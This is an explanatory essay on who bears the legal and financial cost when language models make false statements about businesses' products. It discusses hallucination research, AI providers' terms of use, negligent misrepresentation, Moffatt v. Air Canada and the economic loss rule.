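# Who pays when a language model misdescribes someone else's product

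## How a false product description costs the vendor money

Many people now ask a language model such as ChatGPT what a product does or which one to buy. Some of the answers are false, and the company that makes the product has no part in the conversation. Soundslice, a website for practising from digitised sheet music, is a mild and unusually well-documented case. Its scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that musicians can play back and edit. Its founder, Adrian Holovaty, reads the scanner's error logs to see which images come out badly. In the first half of 2025, he started to find screenshots of ChatGPT sessions in the logs. They contained ASCII tablature, a simple guitar notation that uses only keyboard characters, rather than sheet music.

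Holovaty (2025) recounts in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that the uploads mystified him for weeks. Then he tried ChatGPT himself, and it advised him to open a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it played. Soundslice could not do that, and according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, it had never advertised that it could. PC Gamer's *'Gaslight-driven development'* reports Holovaty's estimate of 5 to 10 images a day for a month or two. That comes to roughly 150 to 600 failed uploads.

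He considered ignoring the problem, which would have meant watching people get frustrated with Soundslice for reasons outside its control. He also considered banners warning ChatGPT users that the feature did not exist, but rejected them as "disproportional and lame". The company eventually wrote a tablature importer, which had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year, and changed the text in its scanner to tell people about it.

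The direct cost to Soundslice was small, "a few hours" of programming by Holovaty's estimate. He minded more that ChatGPT was "making us look bad" by setting false expectations, and he felt that someone else's error had forced the company to act. He reports no lost sales or refunds. The false answers were bringing Soundslice a steady stream of new users, and he was glad to have added something useful to them, so the company may well have gained overall. Simon Willison, a programmer who linked to the post, remarked offhand that building the feature was easier than convincing OpenAI to correct ChatGPT, but Holovaty does not mention having tried.

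Soundslice was lucky that the false statement about it was flattering and that a small team could make it true in an afternoon. Programming could not have helped Anna Mae's, a restaurant-bakery in Millbank, Ontario. According to CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery 'panicked'* (2026), Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's ordinary search results, stated that Anna Mae's would close for good at the end of the month, after a mix-up with a bakery of the same name in Illinois. Cleveland Magazine's *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed* describes a similar problem at an Ohio bookshop in the summer of 2026. Semrush's *How Feature Upvote fixed Google's wrong AI Overview answer* reports that the software company Feature Upvote needed days to get a wrong AI Overview about it corrected, even though it already had the API in dispute (an interface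 through which other programs can connect to its product). Semrush sells tools to businesses that want to manage how AI search presents them, so it has a reason to emphasize such problems.

### Where the false statements come from

A language model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text and produces new text that fits them. It answers without looking anything up unless the developer has connected it to a search tool. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this process produces plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

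The proof compares writing with the easier task of sorting a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. The share of false statements in a model's writing is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, minus two correction terms that are normally small. When facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, a model sorts well and therefore writes well. Arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, have no pattern to learn, so accuracy depends on how often the fact occurred in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays occurred exactly once, we should expect a freshly trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

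Nobody can work out from general knowledge whether a particular small company's music site imports ASCII tablature, just as nobody can work out a stranger's birthday. It is even harder to learn that a feature is missing, because companies publish lists of what their products do and seldom of what they don't. A site that plays guitar notation might easily accept tablature, so a model that gives the likelier answer will sometimes send people to look for an import feature that doesn't exist. This explanation of what happened to Soundslice is a guess, though it fits the facts.

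A model could decline to answer instead, and developers do train models further after this first stage, partly to reduce such errors. The 20% figure applies to the model before this further training, so it is not an error rate for a finished product. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, more than admitting ignorance does.

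Confusion between two firms has a somewhat different cause. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked models to choose. Over 2,925 questions, eight configurations of models from four developers chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37% of the time when they had to answer with only a name. In many of these cases the model answered correctly when the researchers asked about the added fact separately, so it had the knowledge but did not apply it. Hu and colleagues suggest that an association that is strong because it appears often in the training text, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, can outweigh a detail in the question that points to someone else.

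The study used pairs of scientists chosen to be confusing, rather than companies, and switched web search off, so its percentages do not carry over to shopping questions, but the same kind of mix-up plausibly happens with companies. A small firm that shares a name or product category with a better-known one is in the position of the less famous scientist. If the better-known firm has had a data breach or a recall, a model may attribute it to the small one.

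Web search often helps a model describe a product correctly by giving it a page to read, but the model may not receive the whole page. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, planted unguessable codes in websites they had built, then asked about them through the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google and through ten consumer apps. No service read content that appears only after a browser runs the page's JavaScript. OpenAI's service dropped some file formats after fetching them, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a page. The user got no warning of these omissions. Many vendors load their price tables or lists of supported formats by script, so a model may be unable to read correct product facts that every human visitor can see.

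Answers can also be wrong because they rely on old copies of a page. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused a copy fetched for one user to answer another's question, and largely ignored websites' instructions on how long a copy may be reused. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for half an hour to a day or more. A page that had failed to load could stay out of the answers even after its owner fixed it. These delays are short compared with those in the model's own memory, which stops at the date of its training text. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists such outdated facts among the standard causes of false output, along with training sources that contradict one another.

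Chen and colleagues point out that when a cited answer is wrong, readers can't tell whether the fault lies with the page, the retrieval or the model. They also cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Buyers therefore usually don't read the vendor's own website, which might have corrected the error.

### Three parties and two contracts

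The developer is the company that builds and runs the model, or the search or shopping feature based on it. The user asks the question and may act on the answer. A user who acts on it by making a purchase is also the buyer. The vendor is the business whose product the model describes. A misdescription is a false statement of fact by a model about a vendor's product, its terms of sale or the vendor itself.

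The user has a contract with the developer. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, are typical of those for US consumers (people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms). OpenAI warns that the model's answers may be wrong, makes the user responsible for checking an answer before relying on it, and supplies the service "as is". It excludes liability for lost profits and goodwill, even if it has been warned that such losses are possible. It caps all other liability at $100 or what the user paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, so the cap for someone on the free version is $100. Disputes go to private arbitration, one user at a time, unless the user opted out or the claim is small enough for a small claims court. These terms apply only as far as local law allows.

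If the user buys the product, a second contract, between buyer and vendor, covers what the vendor promised. A chatbot's false claim that a music scanner can import tablature is not a promise by the scanner's vendor, but a disappointed buyer may disagree and ask for a refund.

The vendor and the developer ordinarily have no contract. The vendor never agreed to the disclaimer or the $100 cap, so they do not limit its claim as they limit the user's. But the developer also promised the vendor nothing, so the vendor cannot sue for breach of contract. Under OpenAI's terms, business users agree to cover OpenAI's costs when a third party brings a claim arising from their use of the service, so a retailer that copied a misdescription into its catalogue could end up paying OpenAI's costs in the vendor's lawsuit. The terms' arbitration clause also covers any claim relating to OpenAI's services, so a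 vendor whose owner has a ChatGPT account might have to argue that the clause does not apply to its complaint as a bystander.

Without a contract, the vendor has to rely mainly on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order a remedy. Negligence is the tort of harming someone by failing to take reasonable care when one owes them a duty of care. Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The remedy can be damages, which are money the defendant must pay to the person it wronged, or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, for instance to stop publishing a particular sentence.

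### An invented vendor and three false statements

Real cases seldom include a full account of the loss, so an invented one is useful for comparing the rules. The example here is a small company that sells accounting software to other small businesses. Its figures are made up and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

Statement A says the software has a feature it lacks, such as automatic payroll tax filing. Customers write in to ask where the feature is, and some who bought the software for it want refunds. Each month the vendor spends $1,800 on 150 support tickets at $12 each and $1,200 on payment fees and handling for 60 refunds at $20 each, a total of $3,000. The refunded purchase price is not a loss, because those 60 people would not have ordered without the false statement.

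In statement B, the model writes that a regulator fined the vendor for leaking customer data. There was no leak and no fine. A large prospective customer reads the statement and signs with another company, so the vendor loses a contract worth $30,000 in profit. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, has sued Google over a similar accusation.

Statement C is the false claim that the software corrupts records when it imports bank statements. Because of this claim, 100 people who would have bought the software don't. At $50 profit on each sale, the vendor loses $5,000.

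If nobody sues, the costs stay where they first land.

| False statement | Vendor | Buyers | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a feature the software lacks | $3,000 a month | Wasted time, and money tied up until the refund arrives | $0 |
| B: a fine for a data leak | $30,000 | One customer settles for its second choice | $0 |
| C: a defect in bank imports | $5,000 | 100 people pass over the product that suited them best | $0 |

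The vendor can shift some of the cost of statement A to buyers by refusing refunds, if the law and the card companies allow it. The 60 buyers each month would then be left with software that doesn't do what they wanted. The vendor can also build the missing feature, as Soundslice did. If payroll filing cost $9,000 to build (another made-up number) and ended the tickets and refunds, the vendor would recover the money in three months. The model's statement would then be true, and the developer would still have paid nothing.

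The vendor can't fix statements B and C this way, since no product update can remove a fine that no regulator imposed. These errors are also much harder to notice. Holovaty found out about ChatGPT's error because disappointed users came to his site and left screenshots in his logs. People who read about the invented leak or defect never turn up. The accounting vendor sees a prospect go quiet, or a slow month, and has no particular reason to suspect a chatbot. The buyers who stayed away never learn that the answer was wrong, so they have no reason to complain to the developer or trust its model less. Some of the lost sales will go to competitors, who have even less reason to report the mistake.

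## Negligent misrepresentation and why it protects buyers

A company that carelessly gives out false information can owe damages to someone who acted on it and lost money. US lawyers call this claim negligent misrepresentation, and at first sight it fits a chatbot's false product description well. The usual formulation is section 552 (1977) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law published by the American Law Institute, a private legal organization. The Restatement isn't binding on courts, but many state courts follow section 552 or something close to it.

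Under section 552, a claimant has to show five things:

- The defendant supplied false information in the course of its business, or in another transaction in which it had a financial interest.
- It failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information.
- The claimant was the person whom the defendant meant to guide, or one of a limited group of such people. It is also enough if the defendant knew that the recipient would pass the information on to guide the claimant.
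- The claimant justifiably relied on the information, in the kind of transaction that the defendant meant or knew it would influence.
- The reliance cost the claimant money.

Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm, published in 2020, keeps nearly the same structure. Ward Farnsworth, who led the drafting of that volume, explains the thinking behind it in *The Economic Loss Rule* (2015). A defendant is liable if it acted "for the purpose of providing the plaintiff with a basis for reliance" and the plaintiff reasonably relied.

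### Why so few people can sue

The limited group comes from two New York opinions by Judge Benjamin Cardozo. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a bean seller hired public weighers, who gave the buyer a certificate with the wrong weight, and the buyer overpaid. Cardozo let the buyer recover from the weighers, although it had not hired them, because the certificate existed to guide that buyer's payment.

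In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. They supplied 32 signed copies of the balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not which ones. Ultramares relied on a copy when it lent the importer money, and lost the money. Cardozo rejected its negligence claim because a single mistake could otherwise make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He did allow a fraud claim to go to a jury, because certifying figures without genuinely believing them is worse than making a mistake.

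American courts have since split three ways, as the Oregon Supreme Court explained in *Onita Pacific Corp. v. Trustees of Bronson* (1992). Some follow *Ultramares* and require a relationship almost as close as a contract. Others allow claims only from the Restatement's limited group, and a few allow a claim by anyone whose reliance the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. The Restatement's rule is still strict. In *Nycal v. KPMG*, a 1998 Massachusetts case reprinted in the Harvard-hosted collection *Economic Harm*, an investor bought shares in a company, allegedly because of KPMG's audit report. The company went bankrupt two years later. The investor lost its suit because KPMG had not known about the purchase when it delivered the report.

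English law reached a similar result by different reasoning. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked, through its own bank, whether one of its clients was creditworthy. The client's bank, Heller, answered favourably and free of charge, but "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that someone with special skill who undertakes to answer a serious enquiry can owe a duty of care without a contract. But Heller's disclaimer showed that it had not accepted this responsibility, so the agency recovered nothing. According to *Pure economic loss*, from the Hong Kong legal guide CLIC, a duty in common-law countries today usually arises only if the defendant knew the specific purpose of the advice. The guide distinguishes statements to the public from statements made for a particular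 transaction.

### The invented payroll feature

Statement A in the accounting example is the false claim that the vendor's software files payroll taxes automatically. Suppose a buyer asks a chatbot which accounting programs do this, gets the vendor's name, and pays $300 for a year's subscription. The buyer and the vendor could each try to sue the chatbot's developer.

| What the claimant must show | Buyer | Vendor |
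|---|---|---|
| False information, supplied in business | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of reasonable care | Open to dispute | Open to the same dispute |
| Membership of the group the developer meant to guide | Arguable | No, the answer was for the buyer |
| Justified reliance | The buyer relied, but a disclaimer may make that unjustified | None, since the vendor knew the truth |
| Money lost through that reliance | Up to $300, if the vendor refuses a refund | $3,000 a month, but through the buyers' reliance |

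The business requirement is not much of an obstacle to a claim against a chatbot's developer. The Tennessee Supreme Court has held that the tort is not limited to professionals. Some states, including Illinois, require that the defendant be in the business of supplying information to guide others, but that describes a chatbot's developer better than it describes most companies.

Proving carelessness is harder, because a false answer is not enough to show it. Kalai and colleagues' result implies that even a competently trained model will get some rare facts wrong. The buyer would need to identify something the developer should have done differently. Perhaps the model answered from memory when it could have opened the vendor's feature list, or the developer ignored earlier complaints about the same false answer. Evidence of either would mostly be in the developer's records.

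Whether the buyer belongs to a limited group seems to me the hardest element to predict.

The developer serves the general public and does not know this buyer, much as the accountants in *Ultramares* had no particular lender in mind. But the chatbot wrote its answer for one person who had just described the purchase they were considering, unlike a newspaper, which prints the same text for everyone. No employee read the question, so a court would have to decide whether a company knows what its software has processed. English courts have not yet ruled on the scope of the duty for chatbot advice, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*.

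The vendor's claim fails more clearly. Farnsworth gives a very similar example, based on a New Hampshire case. A town hires a builder, then hires a consultant to check the work. The consultant carelessly reports that the work is substandard, and the builder has to spend money redoing it. The builder cannot sue the consultant, because the consultant wrote the report for the town and the builder did not rely on it in any legally relevant way.

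### Looking for a version that covers the vendor

Section 552 refers to people for whose "benefit and guidance" the defendant supplies information. A vendor that pays for placement in a shopping feature could argue that the product descriptions there are partly for its benefit. But it would still have to show that it relied on them, and it knows its own product too well to have done so. The foreseeability test doesn't help the vendor either. A developer can easily foresee that a false description will hurt the vendor, but the test only lets more people sue over their own reliance. Section 552 also has a broader rule for those under a public duty to give information, such as an official who must keep a register, but that rule also covers only losses from reliance.

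Courts have sometimes compensated people who had not relied on anything the defendant told them, such as Farnsworth's example of heirs who lose a bequest because a lawyer botched the will. The heir's claim makes sense because the client hired the lawyer to benefit the heir, whereas a user who asks a language model about accounting software is not trying to benefit any vendor.

A closer precedent is *Spring v. Guardian Assurance* (1994), in which the House of Lords let a man sue his former employer over a carelessly written reference. A prospective employer had relied on the reference, and he had lost the job. The vendor is in almost the same position, but the judges relied heavily on the past employment relationship, and an AI developer has no such relationship with a software company it has never dealt with.

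In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes a wider duty of care that would cover some economic and emotional injuries AI models cause by behaving in ways that closely resemble serious human wrongdoing. An invented fine for a data leak, as in statement B, might qualify if a court thought it resembled a damaging lie, but a wrong entry in a list of features probably would not.

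The vendor has its best chance under the existing tort after it has complained. Suppose the developer replies, without checking, that it has corrected the payroll answer. The vendor therefore takes down a warning on its order page, and the refunds continue. The developer has now given false information to the vendor itself, for the vendor's guidance, and the vendor has relied on it. The claim would cover only the losses caused by the false assurance, and a developer can avoid it by not giving one.

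The vendor also can't easily enforce the user's contract with the AI provider. US law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract that the parties made for its benefit, but Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since July 30, say that they "don't create any legal rights for other people or organisations".

### Readers, mushrooms and aeronautical charts

The buyer has the better claim, but courts have long refused to make publishers pay for errors that mislead their general readers. In *Jaillet v. Cashman*, a New York case from the early 1920s, the financial news service Dow Jones misreported a court decision on its ticker. A reader who traded on the report lost money and sued, but the court dismissed the claim. According to the business law professor Ballam, publishers relied on the case for more than sixty years.

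The same reasoning has protected automated publishers and commercial endorsers. *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* (2011) describes how Google's search engine gave an old news story a new date and investors traded on it. The paper concludes that people were careless but nobody was legally liable for the losses. In a California case described by the law firm Severson & Werson, a shopper bought chicken whose certification as humanely raised was allegedly false. She could not sue for negligent misrepresentation because the certificate addressed the general public. A physical injury might have supported a different claim, but she had not suffered one.

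The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* describes *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people sued a publisher after picking and eating mushrooms that its reference book identified as safe. Both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them, writing that "we place a high priority on the unfettered exchange of ideas". It held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes, and that the ideas in a book are not a product for the purposes of strict liability.

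A developer would like to be treated as Putnam was, but the comparison is imperfect. Putnam bought finished copies of the mushroom book from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited it. A developer's own system writes the false sentence, which makes the developer look more like an author, and *Winter* did not decide what authors owe their readers.

Ten years earlier, the same court had treated published information as a product. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from the crash of an airliner whose pilots were using a Jeppesen chart to approach Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side, in two drawings that appeared to share a scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other 3. The printed numbers were correct, but the trial court found that the drawings made the chart defective. The appeals court agreed that Jeppesen could be liable for a defective product.

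The *Winter* judges reconciled the two cases by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product. A shopping assistant that looks up features and prices is arguably more like a chart than an encyclopedia. But that classification isn't enough to help a buyer of accounting software, because product liability is mainly a remedy for physical harm. Farnsworth uses the example of a toaster. If it explodes, the injured person can sue in tort, but if it merely doesn't toast, the buyer has to rely on contract law. Software that doesn't file payroll taxes causes the second kind of loss.

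Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, works through these comparisons in her essay "Negligent AI Speech" (2023). She concentrates on duty, meaning whether the defendant had to take care towards the claimant. A judge can dismiss a case early for lack of duty, even if the claimant could have proved carelessness and loss. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the essay for the online journal Jotwell in 2024, sets out its three situations. In the first, a user acts on false information and is hurt. In the second, the user acts on it and hurts someone else. In the third, nobody consulted an AI system whose correct answer would have prevented the harm.

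Bambauer expects the result to depend on the analogy that courts choose. If they treat AI output like a book, developers will usually win. The developer of a specialised medical or legal system might owe the higher duty of a professional adviser. She also compares a model to a precocious child who wanders about, whose parents may be liable for failing to supervise it. Kaminski notes that under this comparison, courts would look at what a developer does to find and reduce recurring harms. That approach would suit a case where a model keeps repeating a false product claim after the vendor has complained.

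Her advice for now favours developers. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) quotes her view that courts should start by treating AI output like "Google search results or mass media products". She is not confident that this approach creates the right incentives. In her introduction, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's post *Journal of Free Speech Law*, she points out that a few rich companies now produce much of the kind of misinformation that once came from billions of scattered internet users. Existing duty rules could therefore be too broad, too narrow or both. Her essay is about physical harm, and a buyer who has lost only money starts from a weaker legal position than the people she discusses.

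### What users have agreed to

Even a court that recognised a duty to the buyer would have to consider the terms of use. OpenAI's users agree not to rely on its output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". ConductAtlas (2026), which monitors terms of use, found this wording still in place in October. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are stricter and tell users not to rely on any output "without independently confirming their accuracy".

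These sentences let a developer argue that the user accepted the risk by contract, and that relying on an unchecked answer was unjustified, which would defeat an element of the tort. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a warning that any answer may be wrong does not help the buyer tell which one is, and the developer offers the service so that people will use its answers. Still, a buyer who spent $300 without opening the vendor's feature list would have a difficult case.

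The contract may also prevent the buyer from suing in tort. According to Farnsworth, the most defensible form of the economic loss rule bars one party to a contract from suing the other in negligence for purely financial loss that came from negotiating or performing the contract. Section 5 of the newer Restatement contains a matching exclusion. A chatbot's developer has contracted to answer questions, so it can argue that the buyer's only remedy is under the terms of use. The rule has an exception for clients of professionals such as lawyers and accountants, but a general chatbot is not a member of a profession.

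If the claim survives all this, the cap on damages applies. Someone who used a free service and lost $300 could recover at most $100 from OpenAI or Anthropic, or $200 from Google. For a subscriber who has paid $20 a month for at least a year, the limit rises to $240 at OpenAI, which counts twelve months of fees, and to $120 at Anthropic, which counts six. Anthropic's cap expressly includes negligence. Google's does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but those would be much harder for a buyer to prove than an ordinary mistake.

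The 60 buyers who ask for refunds each month paid a total of $18,000. That would be enough to interest a lawyer if they could claim together, but OpenAI's terms make them claim individually. If at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups the claims into batches of up to 50, but someone still has to find those people and persuade each of them to file. Most would sensibly ask the vendor for a refund instead.

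### Can the buyer hold the vendor to the model's promise?

A customer who asks for a refund because a product lacks a payroll feature may also feel entitled to the feature or to compensation for its absence. The best-known case in which a company had to pay for a chatbot's false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website said Moffatt could book a flight immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

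The tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation and found that every element was met. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, and it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers to customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website". He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another.

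Moffatt received C$650.88, the difference between the C$1,630.36 paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the false statement, but here they equalled what Moffatt would have received if Air Canada had kept the chatbot's promise. Air Canada might have had a defence in its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy.

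The ruling is a small claims decision. In a message to an academic mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the private-law scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it low-level and rather superficially analysed. Its result is still easy to defend, because Air Canada chose the chatbot, put it on its own website and was the only party able to correct it. None of this is true of a software company that ChatGPT describes.

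A buyer could try to close that gap with the doctrine of apparent authority, which can bind a company to promises made by someone who had no actual permission to make them, such as a salesman whose employer secretly forbade him to give discounts. The customer must reasonably have believed that the person spoke for the company, and that belief must come from something the company did, like giving the salesman a desk and business cards. On ordinary facts, the doctrine does not bind a vendor to a chatbot's claims, because the vendor is not responsible for the chatbot's confident tone. OpenAI's terms also warn users that a mention of a company's product does not mean that the company endorses OpenAI or is affiliated with it.

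OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, describe a feature called Businesses in ChatGPT, through which companies can claim their listings and configure "Business Agents". OpenAI warns that other users created these agents unless OpenAI is named as the builder. If the accounting vendor's own agent promises payroll filing, a court could easily follow *Moffatt*, even though the conversation takes place inside ChatGPT. The liability of a vendor that has only claimed its listing is less certain. The buyer could point to the listing as a sign of approval, but correcting an address or a logo is hardly a promise to take responsibility for everything the model writes.

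The vendor can also become responsible by staying silent. Suppose a customer emails to say they are ordering the software for its payroll filing, a feature it lacks, and the vendor takes the money without replying. US contract law can treat that silence as a misrepresentation, because the vendor knew about the mistake and could have corrected it with one sentence, and the customer may then be able to cancel. The vendor therefore has a legal reason to keep answering the 150 support tickets a month. It could reduce the number with a banner on its order page, like the one Holovaty considered and rejected for Soundslice.

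## The economic loss rule and the vendor's lost sales

Ordinary negligence looks more promising for a vendor than negligent misrepresentation, because it doesn't require the claimant to have relied on anything. A pedestrian can sue a careless driver she never noticed. The accounting vendor would argue that the developer took too little care over what its model writes about products, that anyone could foresee the lost sales, and that the developer should pay for them.

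In most US states, a judge would probably dismiss this claim without considering how careful the developer had been. Under the economic loss rule, negligence law generally gives no damages for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. If one of the developer's employees carelessly drove a van into the vendor's office, the vendor could claim for the damaged wall and for the profits it lost during repairs. The model's false statements damaged no property, so the rule applies to both the $3,000 a month the vendor spends because of statement A (the invented payroll feature) and the $5,000 in profit it loses through statement C (the invented defect in bank imports).

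### Broken turbines and blocked streets

Courts use the name "economic loss rule" for two different rules. One keeps parties to a contract, such as disappointed buyers, from turning a contract dispute into a tort claim. The leading case on defective products is *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986), a unanimous US Supreme Court decision. A shipbuilder had ordered turbines costing $1.4 million each for four supertankers. Parts of the turbines wore away, and on one ship somebody had installed a valve backwards. The turbines damaged only themselves, but the companies that had chartered the ships sued the turbine maker in tort for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income.

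Blackmun held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to prevent a product from damaging itself. The parties can decide in their contract who pays if the product fails, and a buyer who accepts a narrower warranty pays less for the product. The charterers had taken the ships "as is" and agreed to bear the cost of repairs. The case arose under maritime law, but the Court adopted the approach that most states already followed on land.

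None of this applies to the vendor, which bought nothing from the developer and never accepted a risk in return for a lower price. But a separate line of cases bars claims by parties that, like the vendor, had no dealings with the defendant.

That line goes back to *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the charterers lost the use of the ship for two weeks. The shipowner could sue over the propeller, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law "does not spread its protection so far" as to cover the charterers. They could not sue because none of their own property was damaged.

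New York's highest court applied the same idea in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods, Inc. v. Finlandia Center, Inc.* (2001). Part of a 39-storey office tower in midtown Manhattan had collapsed, closing more than a dozen blocks for several weeks. Local businesses sued for the income they lost while customers could not reach them. The court limited the landowner's duty to people who suffered injury or property damage, though it conceded that this line was to an extent arbitrary. New York courts still apply this limit. In *1992 Third Realty LLC v Third Ave NY Realty LLC* (2026), a property developer blamed a neighbour's badly maintained building for an order that stopped its construction work, and the appeals court refused it damages for the delay.

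The California Supreme Court gave the fullest recent defence of the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas storage facility near Los Angeles leaked for four months from October 2015, and about 15,000 residents moved out of the area. Businesses within five miles sued the gas company for the income they lost when the residents left. The court unanimously rejected their claims. Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who wrote the opinion, did not doubt that the leak had caused real hardship, but he called the rule the "least-worst" one available. If a shop 4.9 miles away could recover its lost profits, he saw no compelling reason to refuse one 5.1 miles away, a supplier ten miles away, or the employees any of them laid off.

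Section 1 of the Restatement (Third) on economic harm states the majority position that people owe each other "no general duty to avoid the unintentional infliction of economic loss". But the commentary accepts that a duty can exist where the reasons for the rule are weak or absent. Cuéllar explains that California recognises one when the defendant botches a transaction that was meant to benefit the claimant. For example, a restaurant could sue a building contractor for finishing late, even though the restaurant's landlord had hired the contractor. The vendor can't use this exception or the one for heirs who lose a bequest through a botched will.

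### The New Jersey exception

The main decision on the other side is *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), which Open Casebook's *Emotional and Economic Harm* reprints. In July 1981, a chemical escaped from a punctured railway tank car in Newark and caught fire. The authorities evacuated the area within a mile, including the airport terminal where People Express had its offices, and the airline lost twelve hours of bookings and some of its flights. The New Jersey Supreme Court let it sue. The court objected that the usual rule "capriciously showers compensation along the path of physical destruction", regardless of who the claimants are.

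Under the New Jersey test, a defendant owes a duty to particular claimants, or to an "identifiable class" of them, if it knows or has reason to know that its conduct is likely to cost them money. The defendant must be able to foresee not just that somebody will lose money but also what type of people or businesses are in the class, roughly how many there are, how predictable their presence is and what kind of income they stand to lose. Motorists stuck on a nearby highway would not qualify because they were there by chance.

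A vendor that has complained would do fairly well under this test. Before any complaint, the developer knows only that its model will misdescribe some products. Once a vendor gives notice that a specific statement is false, the developer knows the vendor's name, the statement and the kind of loss to expect. In one of the earlier decisions the New Jersey court relied on, Jersey City had likewise known about a leaking sewer for years when a manufacturer had to leave its building during the repairs, and the manufacturer recovered its lost profits.

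But few vendors will be able to use the test. The Stanford tort scholar Robert Rabin described *People Express* in 2006 as "a lonely outpost", and the highest courts of New York and California have declined to follow it.

### How many businesses could sue over one sentence

Courts defend the rule mainly by arguing that financial losses spread. A crash in a tunnel injures a few people and delays thousands, and each delay can cause others. These opinions still reflect the fear of indeterminate liability that Judge Cardozo expressed in *Ultramares*, a case about accountants.

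Liability for a false sentence about one company's software has a more obvious limit, because the sentence identifies its main victim. A court could allow only the business described to sue, without measuring any distances. Cuéllar expressly left open whether the problem of drawing lines would persist in cyberspace. He cited a 2018 Pennsylvania case in which employees sued over stolen personal data. The state's supreme court let their negligence claim proceed although their losses were purely financial, but the defendant was their own employer, which had collected the data.

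Limiting claims to the named business would still exclude others with real losses. If a model wrongly says that the accounting vendor's software files payroll taxes, it may divert customers from competitors whose software does. Those competitors' losses are foreseeable, but they couldn't claim because the false sentence doesn't name them. The vendor's employees and resellers could make a similar complaint about statement C. The limit would be arbitrary, but hardly more so than the present rule, which lets a shop with a broken window recover lost sales but not the undamaged shop next door.

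The developer's total liability is a more serious worry than the number of claimants for each sentence. Suppose a model describes five million products and makes a damaging false statement about 1% of them, each costing the vendor $2,000 a year. The losses come to $100 million a year, but the developer could estimate them by checking a sample of answers, which nobody can do for the losses from next year's oil spill. Under a negligence rule, the developer would also pay only for errors that reasonable care would have prevented. And a popular service can earn more as it answers more questions, whereas the accountants in *Ultramares* earned nothing more from each lender who saw their certificate.

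Each loss would be difficult to prove. The developer may have records of how often its model gave a particular answer, but neither side knows how many readers would otherwise have bought the software. Courts would have to accept estimates or reject many genuine claims.

Vendors might also dislike how developers respond to liability. The Restatement's commentary warns of "exaggerated pressure to avoid an activity altogether". A developer could avoid most of the liability by having its model name only large, well-documented companies. Small vendors would then be protected from false descriptions, but would lose the customers that accurate ones bring. Even the inaccurate answers about Soundslice brought it new users.

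### Whether vendors can protect themselves

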